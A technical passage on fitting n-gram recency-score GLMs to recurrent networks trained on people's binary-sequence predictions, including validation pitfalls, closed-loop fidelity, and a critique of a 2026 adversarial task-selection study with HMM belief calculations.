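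Both kinds of distinction belong to the network's state, so it makes sense to report both scores and to state the scale of each. Godara and colleagues score their GLMs by $R^2$ without stating whether they computed it on log-odds or probabilities. The choice matters most for nearly deterministic sequences, and their networks were trained partly on such sequences.

Research on model compression doesn't settle which objective is better here. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) found in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* that squared error on the raw outputs produced better students than KL divergence, although KL divergence could help with mislabelled data. They wanted students that generalise well, whereas a history-feature model should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

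### Choosing the learning rate

The recency scores depend on the learning rate $\alpha$, so the regression can't solve for $\alpha$ along with the weights. Instead, the researcher tries several values of $\alpha$, and for each one recomputes the scores, refits the weights and checks the fit on the validation set.

The values of $\alpha$ should be evenly spaced in the logarithm of memory length. An occurrence loses half its weight in $\log 0.5/\log(1-\alpha)$ steps, so half-lives of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps correspond to values of about 0.5, 0.29, 0.16, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. Half-lives much longer than the game are hard to tell apart, because the weights decay little before the game ends.

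Each feature set needs its own search over $\alpha$. Suppose the network tracks only how common 1s have been, with a half-life of 11 steps, and a researcher fixes $\alpha$ at 0.3. The unigram scores then decay too fast and fit badly. Trigram scores include information about the last few individual bits, so the GLM can adjust its weights on them to recover some of the lost fit. The network would appear to use trigrams, even though the unigram model fit badly only because of the choice of $\alpha$. Giving the unigram model two scores per symbol, one fast and one slow, is a useful check on any apparent need for longer n-grams.

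### Holding out whole sequences

Histories from the same sequence can be very similar. For example, the histories before guesses 30 and 31 share their first 29 bits, and their recency scores are only one update apart. If a researcher randomly assigns individual steps to the training and test sets, nearly every test history will closely resemble one in the training set, so a model can score well on the test by memorising particular sequences.

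Keeping sequences whole prevents this, but only if the sequences differ from one another. Godara and colleagues point out that in highly predictable environments, different participants' data are partly redundant. If the source strictly alternates, only two bit sequences are possible, so holding out half of the participants tests almost nothing. The researcher should put duplicate sequences in the same set, or hold out whole environments.

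The number of sequences also limits the score's precision. A hundred games give 5,000 histories but only a hundred independent units, or fewer if some are duplicates. A confidence interval should come from resampling whole sequences, much as Ezaki and colleagues resampled whole inputs along with all the responses to each.

### Why single weights are unreliable

In the previous section, a GLM with a weight of 4 on $Q_1$ and a constant of −2 approximated frequency matching. If $Q_0 + Q_1 = 1$, a GLM with weights of 2 on $Q_1$ and −2 on $Q_0$, and no constant, makes exactly the same predictions. Both versions therefore fit the data equally well, and which one results depends on the fitting method.

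A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the objective, so it favours the second version, where that sum is 8 instead of 16. A lasso penalty adds a multiple of the sum of absolute weights, which is 4 in both versions, so it favours neither. Someone who read the first version literally would conclude that 0s have no effect on the network's policy.

Correlated features that are not exact duplicates cause a similar problem. Their weights can change a lot between training sets, or when the penalty changes, but the predictions and the fit hardly change because a rise in one weight can offset a fall in another. The effect of a penalty also depends on the features' units. Run length can reach 10, while a recency score never exceeds 1, so researchers usually rescale the features to have equal spread before applying a penalty.

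Real causes of behaviour can also be hard to separate. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) notes that a repeated choice can reflect a higher expectation of reward, a habit of repeating choices, or both. In the bit game, if a player is nearly always right, their last guess nearly always equals the last bit, so no regression on those games can separate the effects of the guess and the bit well. A researcher can separate these effects in a network by feeding it histories in which the guess and the bit differ.

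A good fit doesn't guarantee that the fitted model relies on the same inputs as the network. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared open language models with the closed ones they stand in for, and found that models with similar predictions did not necessarily depend on the same inputs. It is safer to remove a whole group of related features, refit, and report how much the test score falls.

### Comparing unigram, bigram and trigram models

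A model that adds features to a smaller one can never fit the training set worse, as measured by the objective minimised in fitting, because the extra weights can be set to zero. The models therefore have to be compared on held-out sequences. They also have to include the same run-length and recent-outcome features, so that only their n-grams differ.

A raw parameter count overstates how much larger the trigram model is, because at most seven of the 14 n-gram scores are independent. Standard corrections such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which subtract a penalty for each parameter, are designed for noisy observations. The network's probabilities have no noise, and the researcher can generate as many histories as they like. With enough histories, the criteria would select the larger model for an improvement too small to matter.

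The size of the improvement on held-out sequences is a better guide, especially when expressed as a share of the smaller model's remaining error. Going from $D^2 = 0.60$ to $0.90$ removes three quarters of that error, while going from $0.90$ to $0.91$ removes a tenth. As a control, the researcher can add the same number of irrelevant features to the smaller model, such as bigram scores computed from a different sequence. If these help as much as the real bigram scores, the gain came from the extra parameters.

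In models without interactions, a gap between a bigram model and a unigram model that includes the last outcome is evidence about alternation, not about bigrams in general. If each model has its own $\alpha$, the models are no longer nested, because bigram scores with one learning rate cannot reproduce unigram scores with another. Including the unigram scores in the bigram model, at their own rate, restores the nesting.

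### Which histories to use

If the GLM had exactly the right features and form, fitting it to any sufficiently varied set of histories would give the same predictions, because the target has no noise. A real GLM is an approximation, and it fits best on the kinds of history that are most common in its training set. A researcher can therefore test a GLM by fitting it separately to two sets of histories. If the two fits make clearly different predictions for the same history, the model is incomplete.

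Sequences from the task are the natural starting point. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that policy distillation usually relies on data that the teacher collected by acting. A score on such data measures how well the fitted model matches behaviour that actually occurs, but the data may not be enough to separate the features' effects. In a strictly alternating game, for example, run length is always 1 and the last bit determines the one before it, so several quite different rules make the same predictions.

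Using every sequence of a fixed length removes these correlations. Godara and colleagues generated all 32,768 bit sequences of length 15 for a separate check on their networks, grouping the sequences by the network's outputs. The full set weights every sequence equally, as a fair coin would, so only one in 16 ends in a run of five or more identical bits. If a source repeats its last bit nine times in ten, about two thirds of its sequences end in such a run. A model could therefore handle long runs badly and still score well on the full set.

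The full set also contains many sequences unlike anything in the network's training, so the network's output on them may be an accident of how it extrapolates. Fifteen-bit sequences can't show whether the network remembers earlier bits. The bit-game network also receives its own guesses as input, and there are more than a billion ways to pair 15 guesses with 15 bits, so a researcher has to sample the guesses or fix them by a rule. Holding out random sequences is a weak test of the fitted model, because almost every held-out sequence has a neighbour in the model's training set that differs only in its oldest bit.

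A smaller set of histories can be more informative if the rival models disagree on it. In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) trained transformers to choose which tools to consult before answering a question. They tested whether each network behaved like a planner that considers all the remaining steps or like a rule that looks one step ahead. Before testing the networks, they picked 1,024 histories from a pool of 200,000 tasks on which the two rules clearly favoured different actions. Networks rewarded for the final answer chose the planner's action 88.7% of the time. Networks rewarded for immediate progress chose it 11.4% of the time and the one-step rule's action 86.5% of the time.

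The same approach works for n-grams. A researcher can fit a unigram and a bigram model, search for the histories on which the two differ most, and see which model is closer to the network on them. According to Wu and colleagues, if the network is within $\epsilon$ of one candidate on average, and the candidates are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, that candidate is the closest. The test can only choose among the listed candidates, and because it uses unusual histories, it does not measure the fit on ordinary ones.

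### When the copy acts alone

All the scores so far measure one-step fidelity by comparing the network's and the copy's next actions after the same history. In a closed loop, the copy's actions become part of its later histories. A small error can then lead to a history that was not in the fitting data, where the next error may be larger.

Wu and colleagues bound the damage. Let $B$ be the range of possible final scores and $V$ the average final score. Over $T$ steps,

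$$|V_{\text{network}} - V_{\text{copy}}| \le B \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,|p_t - q_t|$$

where the average is over histories that one of the two policies generates. The proof imagines the two playing side by side, with their random draws matched so that they choose the same action as often as possible. After a shared history, they differ with probability $|p_t - q_t|$. Until they first differ, their games are identical, so the sum is at least the probability that the games ever diverge.

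For 50 guesses with an average gap of 0.01, that probability is at most one half. For a 500-step task, the bound reaches 1 at an average gap of 0.002, so it no longer limits the probability.

Whether copies do that badly depends on the task. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) distilled networks into linear policies from recorded games. Small errors compounded quickly when the task was to balance a pendulum, but they had little effect when it was to rock a car out of a valley, where plain imitation was enough.

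In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard found that a closer fit could accompany worse play in a similar balancing task. They used decision trees with a linear model at each leaf to copy networks that estimate the future reward of each action. For one network, pruning the trees cut the typical error in estimated reward from 3.30 to 1.13, but the copy's score fell from 19.4 to 15.2. The network scored 500, and random play scored 21.4. Copies of another network that also scored 500 reached 74.9 with an error of 1.34. Green and Sheppard suggest that the copies of the first network reached situations for which that network had never learned a reliable policy. Measuring error in estimated reward may also explain part of the mismatch, because a small error can change which action looks best.

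One solution is to let the fitted GLM play, run the frozen network on the resulting histories to get the network's probabilities, add the histories and probabilities to the training set, and refit the GLM. Dispoto and colleagues note that this loop, called DAgger, reduces the compounding of errors but requires access to the teacher throughout. That access is easy to provide when the teacher is a small GRU.

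Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, compared letting the student generate the training data with letting the teacher generate it, using students about a quarter of the teacher's size. On Atari games, students reached 94% of the teacher's score with their own data and 86% with the teacher's. On games with randomly generated levels, they reached 78% and 72%. In simulated robot control, they reached 99% with either.

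Dispoto and colleagues add a term to their objective that favours accuracy where the choice of action affects the reward. This helps a limited copy perform well. But a history-feature model is meant to find the state the network uses, and the added term allows errors on distinctions that don't affect reward, even though they may be part of that state.

In the bit game, guesses don't affect the bits, so if the GLM uses only features of the bits, its own guesses never change its later predictions. The two kinds of fidelity can differ only through guess features and the network's guess input. They can differ much more in a task where actions determine what the player sees next.

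Ezaki and colleagues' 2026 experiment shows how this can go wrong after a successful held-out test. They simulated 17 language-model agents on a circle. Each agent read a description of the others' positions and chose to advance, stay or move back. One 100-step run took 1,700 model calls, so the researchers fitted substitutes that needed less computation and predicted the three action probabilities from 15 or 39 numerical features. They trained one substitute for each of three ways of describing the positions, using cross-entropy loss, and held out whole inputs for testing.

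All three substitutes passed the held-out test, but only one had training data that adequately covered the situations that arose in running populations. The researchers stopped work on the other two. The remaining substitute predicted that agents would stay put in some of those situations when the language model moved. The researchers revised it to correct this, froze it and compared it with 44 new runs. Its average predictions of actions and final alignment improved, though not for every outcome they measured.

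These agents had no memory between steps, so the experiment did not test history features. But the failure came from the choice of training inputs, so a history-feature model fitted only to convenient sequences could fail the same way.

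## A 2026 study of networks trained on people's predictions of binary sequences

Godara and colleagues used history-feature models as a check at the end of a larger project. They wanted one model of how people predict binary sequences from any two-state HMM. Such a source is described by four numbers, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1, so no experiment can cover every source, and many randomly chosen ones would be uninformative. They therefore used the model's failures to choose which source to show people next.

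### Choosing the next task

They call the method adversarial construction. It repeats four steps:

1. Collect 100 people's guesses on one source.
2. Fit a GRU to all the guesses so far.
3. Search for the source on which the GRU's accuracy falls furthest below that of an ideal learner.
4. Give that source to the next 100 people.

The shortfall in step 3 is called the regret. If $J(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ is the share of guesses that policy $\pi$ gets right on average on source $\mathcal{M}$, and $\pi^{\text{IL}}$ is the ideal learner, the regret is

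$$d(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = J(\pi^{\text{IL}}, \mathcal{M}) - J(\pi, \mathcal{M})$$

The method assumes that people adapt fairly well to whatever task they face. If so, when the GRU does much worse than a good learner on a task, people are probably using a strategy that the GRU has not yet learned.

The ideal learner knows that the source has two states and that each is equally likely at the start. It infers the four numbers from the bits, and its prior favours sources that are close to deterministic. It guesses 1 with a probability equal to its estimate that the next bit is a 1, which doesn't maximise accuracy. On a coin that lands 1 four times in five, a learner who knew the coin's bias and guessed this way would be right 68% of the time, while one who always guessed 1 would be right 80% of the time. A policy can therefore outperform the ideal learner and have negative regret.

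Godara and colleagues tested 1,400 people, 100 on each of 14 sources, and excluded nobody. The first source was a coin, with $r_1 = r_2$. The loop chose five more, and the researchers drew the other eight at random for comparison. Participants knew only how to enter guesses and how accuracy affected the reward.

### The six tasks

The table lists the coin task and the five tasks the loop selected. The last column shows what information from the history a player who already knew the source would need.

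| Task | Source | Useful information in the history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A coin | None |
| 2 | 0 and 1 alternate almost perfectly | The last bit |
| 3 | The two states alternate, and one of them emits a random bit | Which state comes next |
| 4 | Long stable periods with rare switches | The belief about the current state |
| 5 | One bit nearly always, with rare independent exceptions | None |
| 6 | Task 3 with 0 and 1 swapped | Which state comes next |

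A strategy that worked earlier fails in each task. A network trained only on coin data relies on how common each bit is, which is useless when the bits alternate. In task 3, a player who always expects the opposite of the last bit is wrong whenever the random state repeats it. Task 5 behaves like a biased coin again, so the GRU probably struggled there because it had learned to react to an unusual bit that it should have ignored.

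On every task the loop chose, people came closer to the ideal learner than the GRU had predicted. Godara and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that people had strategies the model lacked. Selection probably explains part of the gap, though, because searching for the GRU's worst task favours tasks on which it extrapolates badly. By the sixth task, the regret predicted before data collection nearly matched that of the refitted GRU. Task 6 was also a mirror image of task 3, which suggested that the search had run out of new kinds of source.

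To test the method, the researchers also trained GRUs on the coin data plus five of the eight random sources, using ten different selections of five. They scored each GRU by its worst result when predicting people's guesses on sources outside its training set. The GRUs trained on the loop's tasks had a better worst result at every size of training set. The comparison is uneven, because the held-out sources for the randomly trained GRUs always included all five of the loop's extreme tasks. The loop's GRUs had fewer of these left to predict as training went on, and the final one had none. A second test avoided this problem by using two sequences with structure that was missing from the loop's tasks, such as alternation with occasional repeats. The loop's final GRU followed people's average guesses more closely on both, although the GRU it was compared with had been trained on a third more data.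 The researchers partly hand-picked these sequences.

### What the distilled models fitted

After each round, Godara and colleagues fitted three GLMs to the GRU's policy. One used recency scores for unigrams, one for bigrams and one for trigrams, alongside the other history features. The first GRU was trained only on the coin task, and the unigram GLM fitted it reasonably well. That GLM's $R^2$ fell substantially as the loop added tasks, while the bigram GLM's stayed high. The trigram GLM did little better than the bigram GLM, despite having more parameters. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give their values in the text.

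The pattern is consistent with the network coming to rely on how often the sequence had recently alternated. With a shared $\alpha$ and no interaction terms, bigram scores add only the frequency of recent alternation to a unigram model that includes the last outcome, so the fall in the unigram GLM's fit points to alternation in particular. Relying on alternation also makes sense given the tasks, because a player needs to know whether the sequence has been alternating to tell task 2 from task 4.

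The result is weaker evidence that the method of choosing tasks caused the change. Each round added data from 100 people as well as a new source, and the researchers report distilling only the GRUs trained on the loop's tasks. They had already trained the same kind of GRU on random sources. If the unigram fit fell just as far for those networks, any varied set of tasks would have had the same effect.

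### Clustering every 15-bit sequence

The second analysis sorted the sequences without using history features. The researchers ran the first and the final GRU on all 32,768 sequences of 15 bits and recorded the log-odds of guessing 1 at the last two steps. They sorted the sequences into two clusters with a Gaussian mixture, which treats the points as a blend of bell-shaped clouds. For the first GRU, the clusters differed mainly in the share of 1s. For the final GRU, the clusters had similar shares of 1s but differed in how often the bits alternated.

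This agrees with the distillation result, but a much simpler network could produce the same clusters. Suppose a network always predicts that the last bit will repeat. Its last two outputs have the same sign exactly when the last two bits match, so the mixture could split the sequences by whether those bits match. Sequences whose last two bits differ alternate at 54% of their 14 transitions on average, against 46% for the rest, and both groups have equal shares of 1s. The clusters would therefore differ in alternation frequency even though the network did not track it.

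The distillation can rule this network out if the unigram GLM included the last outcome, because that GLM would then fit this network well. The two analyses together are therefore stronger evidence than the clustering alone. Both are about behaviour, since the clustering used the network's outputs, not its seven hidden units.

### Missing details

The paper omits several details that would affect the interpretation. It doesn't give $\alpha$ or specify whether each GLM had its own, and an unsuitable $\alpha$ can make a unigram model fail for reasons unrelated to n-grams. It doesn't list the exact features or interactions. It also doesn't specify which histories the researchers used to fit the GLMs, whether they held any out for scoring, or how they set the guesses that the GRU receives as input. It doesn't report how much the $R^2$ values varied between GRUs trained from different random starting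 weights. The paper's record lists one version, from 3 February 2026, and no code.

### When bigram counts are enough

Godara and colleagues call the bigram representation "the minimal state representation sufficient for optimal performance in this HMM family". This is a mathematical claim about the sources, and fitting a model to a network trained on human guesses can't establish it. The network could use bigrams because people do, whether or not bigrams are optimal.

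The claim is true if the player can see the state. When one state always emits 1 and the other always emits 0, the bits form a first-order Markov chain, in which the next bit depends only on the last one. For a player who doesn't know the transition probabilities, *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives the best prediction under a standard prior that treats the symbols alike. If the last bit was $u$, and $N_{u0}$ and $N_{u1}$ count how often 0 and 1 have followed $u$, it is

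$$P(\text{next bit is } 1) = \frac{N_{u1} + a}{N_{u0} + N_{u1} + 2a}$$

where the constant $a$ comes from the prior. The player needs the four bigram counts and the last bit. The first bit would do instead of the last, because a sequence that starts with 0 has equal numbers of 01s and 10s if it ends in 0, and one extra 01 if it ends in 1.

This result does not hold when emissions are noisy. In the long run, the bigram frequencies of a binary sequence have only two independent values, the share of 1s and how often a 1 follows a 1. A two-state HMM has four parameters, so different HMMs can share the same bigram frequencies. For example, the source from the first section switches states with probability 0.1 and emits a 1 with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2. Its successive bits match 75.6% of the time, as do those of a noiseless Markov chain that switches with probability 0.244.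 Both sources also emit equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so bigram counts cannot distinguish them, however long the sequence.

Trigram frequencies have four independent values, the same as the number of parameters. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* that spectral methods for learning to predict an HMM combine unigram, bigram and trigram statistics.

### Two pairs of histories

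Even a player who knows the four numbers can't make the ideal prediction from bigram counts. That prediction uses the standard belief update, which weights each state by the probability that it would emit the observed bit, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then allows for a switch between states. *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) gives the update in general form.

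Let $b$ be the probability that the source is in state 1 just before it emits a bit. In the source above, $b$ changes as follows:

$$\text{after a 1:}\quad b \leftarrow 0.1 + 0.8\,\frac{0.9\,b}{0.1 + 0.8\,b} \qquad\qquad \text{after a 0:}\quad b \leftarrow 0.1 + 0.8\,\frac{0.1\,b}{0.9 - 0.8\,b}$$

Each denominator is the probability of the bit that has just appeared. The 0.1 and 0.8 outside the fractions account for the switch, since a source in state 1 with probability $x$ will be in state 1 at the next step with probability $0.9x + 0.1(1-x) = 0.1 + 0.8x$. The next bit is a 1 with probability $0.1 + 0.8b$.

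The calculation starts from $b = 0.5$. After a 0, the fraction is $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$, so $b$ becomes 0.18. After a second 0, the fraction is $0.018/0.756 = 0.024$, so $b$ becomes 0.119. The table continues the calculation for four histories.

| History | $b$ after each bit | Ideal probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 001011 | 0.180, 0.119, 0.539, 0.192, 0.645, 0.854 | 0.783 |
| 010011 | 0.180, 0.631, 0.228, 0.125, 0.551, 0.834 | 0.767 |
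| 1101 | 0.820, 0.881, 0.461, 0.808 | 0.746 |
| 0001 | 0.180, 0.119, 0.112, 0.525 | 0.520 |

The histories 001011 and 010011 both start with 0, and each contains one 00, two 01s, one 10 and one 11. A player who kept only the first bit and the bigram counts would make the same prediction after both, but the ideal predictions differ by 0.016. The pair of 0s is more recent in 010011, so it affects the ideal prediction more.

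The histories 1101 and 0001 end in the same bigram, but their ideal predictions differ by 0.226. In 1101, the 0 could easily be noise, and the final 1 restores most of the player's confidence in state 1. In 0001, the final 1 is about as likely to be noise as a switch. In the noiseless chain with the same bigram frequencies, the ideal prediction after both histories would be 0.756.

The first pair rules out counts as a sufficient state, but not recency scores. The scores for 00 and 10 differ between 001011 and 010011 because these bigrams occur at different times in the two sequences. In principle, recency scores preserve the whole history, but in practice their usefulness depends on how closely a GLM can approximate the ideal prediction from them.

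### What counts as optimal performance

The ideal probability differs within each pair, but all four probabilities are above 0.5, so a player who only wants to maximise correct guesses should guess 1 in all four cases. With this source, the best guess is always the last bit.

*How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a result that explains why. When a two-state source switches with probability $q$ in either direction, the possibility of a switch keeps the log-odds carried over to the next step smaller in size than $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. If a state emits its less likely bit with probability $s$, a new bit moves the log-odds by $\log\frac{1-s}{s}$. Here $q$ and $s$ are both 0.1, so both expressions equal 2.2 and the new bit always outweighs the earlier evidence. The same holds whenever $s \le q$. The minimal state for best guesses is then the last bit, which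 is coarser than any set of bigram scores.

If the emission noise rate is higher than the switching rate, the best guess can need much more memory. Suppose $q = 0.05$ and $s = 0.2$. The histories 1000011110 and 1111000010 both start with 1, end in 10, and contain three 00s, three 11s, two 10s and one 01. The ideal probability of a 1 is 0.607 after the first and 0.289 after the second, so the best guesses are opposite, and bigram counts with the first symbol are insufficient even under the most lenient meaning of optimal performance. Recency scores do much better on this pair because most of the 1s are more recent in the first history.

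However, people and the networks trained on their predictions give graded responses. The difference between 0.746 and 0.520 matters in every game for a policy that, like the ideal learner, guesses 1 in proportion to its probability.

### A task with no sufficient window

Task 3 is harder for n-grams, although Godara and colleagues say that it requires tracking bigram frequencies. Suppose state A always emits 1, state B emits 1 one time in five, and the two always alternate. A 0 must have come from B, so the next bit must be a 1 from A. After that, the player can keep track of which state produces each bit.

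After 0111, the last bit came from A and B is next, so the probability of a 1 is 0.2. After 01111, A is next and a 1 is certain. Both histories end in 111, so the last three bits can't distinguish them. Longer runs of 1s defeat a window of any fixed length in the same way, because the probability depends on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. Once the player has seen a 0, they can track the state perfectly by keeping that one bit of information in memory.

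The loss from using a short window is moderate because long runs of 1s are uncommon. The table gives the best possible accuracy for a player who knows the source.

| What the player remembers | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last bit | 80% |
| Last two bits | 84% |
| Last three bits | 88% |
| Whose turn it is | 90% |

A GLM with a run-length feature has the information it needs but can't use it properly, because a single weight on run length pushes the prediction steadily in one direction as the run grows, while the ideal prediction goes back and forth.

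### How close short summaries can come

For the source that switches one time in ten, the last few bits are nearly all a player needs to predict the next one. The next table gives the average uncertainty about the next bit for a player who knows the source and makes the best use of a window of recent bits. A fair coin has an uncertainty of one bit.

| Window | Uncertainty about the next bit |
|---|---|
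| None | 1.000 bits |
| Last bit | 0.802 bits |
| Last two bits | 0.775 bits |
| Last three bits | 0.768 bits |
| Last four bits | 0.767 bits |

Old bits lose their influence because each possible switch makes the past less relevant. Wen and colleagues prove that if two players hold different beliefs and then see the same bit, the gap between their log-odds shrinks to at most $1-2q$ times its previous size, which is 80% here. Shared bits therefore bring the beliefs from any two histories closer together, but never completely. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026) gives a cruder bound of $c^M$ on the average error of a window of $M$ symbols, where $c$ depends on how much the two states overlap in their next states and their emissions. For this source $c = 1.44$, so the bound grows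 with the window and doesn't show that old bits lose influence.

Feng and Meng prove that a player with finite memory can only approximate a two-state HMM in which every transition and emission is possible, unless the bits are independent. The number of memory states needed grows without limit, but slowly, as the permitted error goes to zero. For a source with the same emissions that switches one time in five, 29 memory states are enough to give the probability of any future event to within about 10% of its true value, and at least six are necessary.

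How much a bigram captures depends on the source. Dai and colleagues compared two four-state HMMs. One forgot its state quickly and had nearly noiseless emissions, and a bigram predictor was close to optimal for it. In the other, the state changed slowly and the emissions were noisy, so a good predictor had to combine evidence over a long context. A pretrained language model, Qwen-3-1.7B, behaved differently on the two sources. On the slow, noisy one, it needed only 64 symbols of context for its predictions to match those of a model with a separate weight for each of the last four symbols. Its predictions still differed from the bigram predictor's after 4,096 symbols.

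The adversarial loop favoured sources that suit bigrams. Godara and colleagues report that random sampling mostly produced sources whose two states had similar emissions, while the loop chose sources with clearly different emissions, many of them nearly deterministic. A bigram GLM's high $R^2$ on networks trained on the loop's tasks may not carry over to networks trained on noisier tasks.

The GLM's form also matters, because the ideal update gives old evidence more weight when recent bits conflict. For the source that switches one time in ten, changing the third-last bit from 0 to 1 raises the log-odds that the next bit is 1 by 0.18 if the last two bits were 11, and by 0.81 if they were 01. A GLM without interaction terms has to use the same value in both cases.

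A recency score has a related problem with long runs. Near even odds, the ideal update is almost linear and matches a unigram recency score with $\alpha = 0.2$. But during a long run of 1s, the ideal belief soon levels off, while the linear version keeps growing. After such a run, a single 0 tips the ideal belief towards the other state, but it takes four 0s to tip the linear version. One reason to include a term for the last outcome in a GLM is that it would help the model respond faster.

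Wen and colleagues measured this effect in simulations with continuous observations instead of bits. With a switching probability of 1/256, the straight-line version was close to the exact belief over short sequences. After 2,048 observations, its average KL divergence from the exact belief was 5.53 nats, while two simple updates that level off stayed close. GRUs can also learn to level off. By the researchers' criterion, GRUs trained to copy the exact belief on short sequences remained accurate on long ones at all six switching rates tested.

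A GRU trained on people's guesses could therefore remember rare switches better than a bigram GLM can express. Task 4 is most likely to reveal this, and task 3 would reveal a failure to track whose turn it is. An overall $R^2$ could miss both, since only a minority of histories separate the models. Researchers could test the final GRU directly by giving it the same stretch of task 3 followed by either 0111 or 01111 and checking whether its next prediction changes.

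## What a good fit does and does not show about the network's internal state

Suppose a history-feature model reproduced a network's probabilities exactly after every possible history. Write $H$ for a history, $\phi(H)$ for its features and $\pi(H)$ for the probability that the network guesses 1. An exact fit means that

$$\pi(H) = \sigma(\beta\cdot\phi(H) + b) \quad \text{for every } H$$

so any two histories with the same features get the same probability. The features are then a sufficient state for the policy. It doesn't follow that the policy needs all of them, or that the hidden state contains them in any recognisable form.

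### What follows from an exact fit

A good fit shows that the features are sufficient for each guess taken separately, but they may not be sufficient as the network's memory. For example, a model whose only feature is the bit two places back exactly fits the earlier policy of guessing that bit. But a network that stored only that bit couldn't follow the policy, because it would also need the most recent bit to make its next guess.

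A summary of the history is next-step sufficient if it holds everything in the history that helps to predict the next symbol. Shalizi and Shalizi show in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* that such a summary is sufficient for the whole future if it is also recursively calculable, meaning that the new summary depends only on the old summary and the new symbol. By the same reasoning, if two histories with equal features still have equal features after any shared continuation, a policy's action probabilities stay equal too.

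Unigram recency scores meet this condition because each can be computed from its previous value and the new bit. Updating run length or bigram scores also requires the previous bit, updating trigram scores requires the previous two, and updating a lag-two term requires the lag-one term. If a GLM with only a lag-two term fits, the state must still include the latest bit, even though the GLM gives it no weight.

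Recency scores are almost guaranteed to be sufficient, because unigram scores alone distinguish all histories and any policy is some function of them. A good fit is informative because it shows that a weighted sum of the scores is enough.

The weighted sum also shows why sufficient features need not be minimal. Suppose a bigram model with one shared $\alpha$ and no interactions fits exactly. Let $S$ be the sum of the four scores, each multiplied by its weight $w$. If the last bit was $u$ and the new bit is $v$, then

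$$S \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\, w_{uv}$$

So the running number $S$ and the last bit determine every later prediction, even though the model lists four separate scores for 00, 01, 10 and 11. A network could store only $S$ and the last bit and still produce the same outputs as one that stored all four scores.

The network's hidden state is a sufficient state, and any sufficient state determines the minimal state. So if the features are minimal, they must be a function of the hidden vector, though that function may be very complicated.

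### The minimal state as a grouping of histories

Write $Hc$ for the history $H$ followed by a sequence $c$ of further inputs. In this notation, the earlier condition for $H$ and another history $H'$ to belong to the same minimal state is

$$\pi(Hc) = \pi(H'c) \quad \text{for every } c, \text{ including the empty one}$$

Shalizi and Shalizi build the same kind of grouping for random sequences. They group two histories together if both give the same probabilities for everything that could come next, and call the groups causal states. The causal states are the only minimal sufficient summary, apart from relabelling. Despite the name, the definition does not establish that the states are causes, and Shalizi and Shalizi say it is unclear whether they are causal in a strong sense.

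Unlike a plain random sequence, a policy also responds to inputs. If we grouped histories by a network's likely next guesses, the groups would depend on which bits the source was likely to send. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, avoid this dependence by comparing future outputs given the future inputs. This method matches the definition above and makes the states a property of the device alone.

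Exact equality is too strict for a network with graded memory. Suppose the policy is a unigram GLM with a weight of 4 and $\alpha = 0.3$. Flipping the bit from forty steps ago changes the log-odds by less than a millionth, but the exact definition still puts the two histories in different states, and every history becomes its own state. In practice, a researcher has to choose a tolerance and group histories whose outputs differ by no more than that amount under every continuation. The grouping is no longer unique, because history A can be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart. A claim such as "the network's state is the bigram scores" therefore needs a stated tolerance.

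There is a theory of approximate sufficiency, but it concerns reward. Patil, Mahajan and Precup (2024), in *On learning history-based policies for controlling Markov decision processes*, study features that a network can update step by step. Suppose these features predict the immediate reward to within $\epsilon$ and the distribution of the next state to within $\delta$, after every history. A policy planned from the features then loses at most

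$$2\,\frac{\epsilon + \gamma\delta\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy. Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\kappa$ measures how sharply the estimated value changes from one state to another. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0$, reward errors of up to 0.01 allow a loss of 0.4. The guarantee needs a limit on the worst error, whereas a GLM's score is an average. It also can't identify the state a particular network uses, because policies with quite different memories can earn the same reward.

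### Missing feature or missing interaction

A GLM can fit poorly because it lacks a feature or because it can't combine its features in the right way. Suppose a network guesses 1 with probability 0.9 when the last two bits match and 0.1 when they differ, and all four pairs are equally common. A GLM on the last two bits can do no better than predict 0.5 every time, so its $R^2$ is zero even though those bits fully determine the network's guess probability. A GLM on the last bit alone also has an $R^2$ of zero, but because it lacks a feature. The decision-tree check described earlier distinguishes the two cases, since a tree fits exactly with the last two bits and still has an $R^2$ of zero with the last bit alone.

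For features that take only a few values, we can measure both problems without choosing a flexible model. Group the histories by their feature values. No function of the features can explain variation in the log-odds within a group, so the best possible score is

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance within groups}}{\text{total variance}}$$

and the GLM's shortfall splits into two parts:

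$$1 - R^2_{\text{GLM}} = (1 - R^2_{\max}) + (R^2_{\max} - R^2_{\text{GLM}})$$

The part in the first brackets comes from missing features and the rest from the form of the GLM. In the example, the two-bit model's shortfall is 0 + 1 and the one-bit model's is 1 + 0.

Recency scores rarely repeat exactly, so they have to go into bins. Each bin should be narrow enough that the GLM's prediction barely changes within it, but wide enough to hold several histories.

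Whether a model is missing a feature or an interaction depends on the feature list. If "do the last two bits match?" counts as a feature, the two-bit model is missing a feature. The distinction still matters for questions about memory, because an interaction only combines features already on the list, while a missing feature that cannot be computed from the list means the network stores additional information.

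### How a good score can mislead

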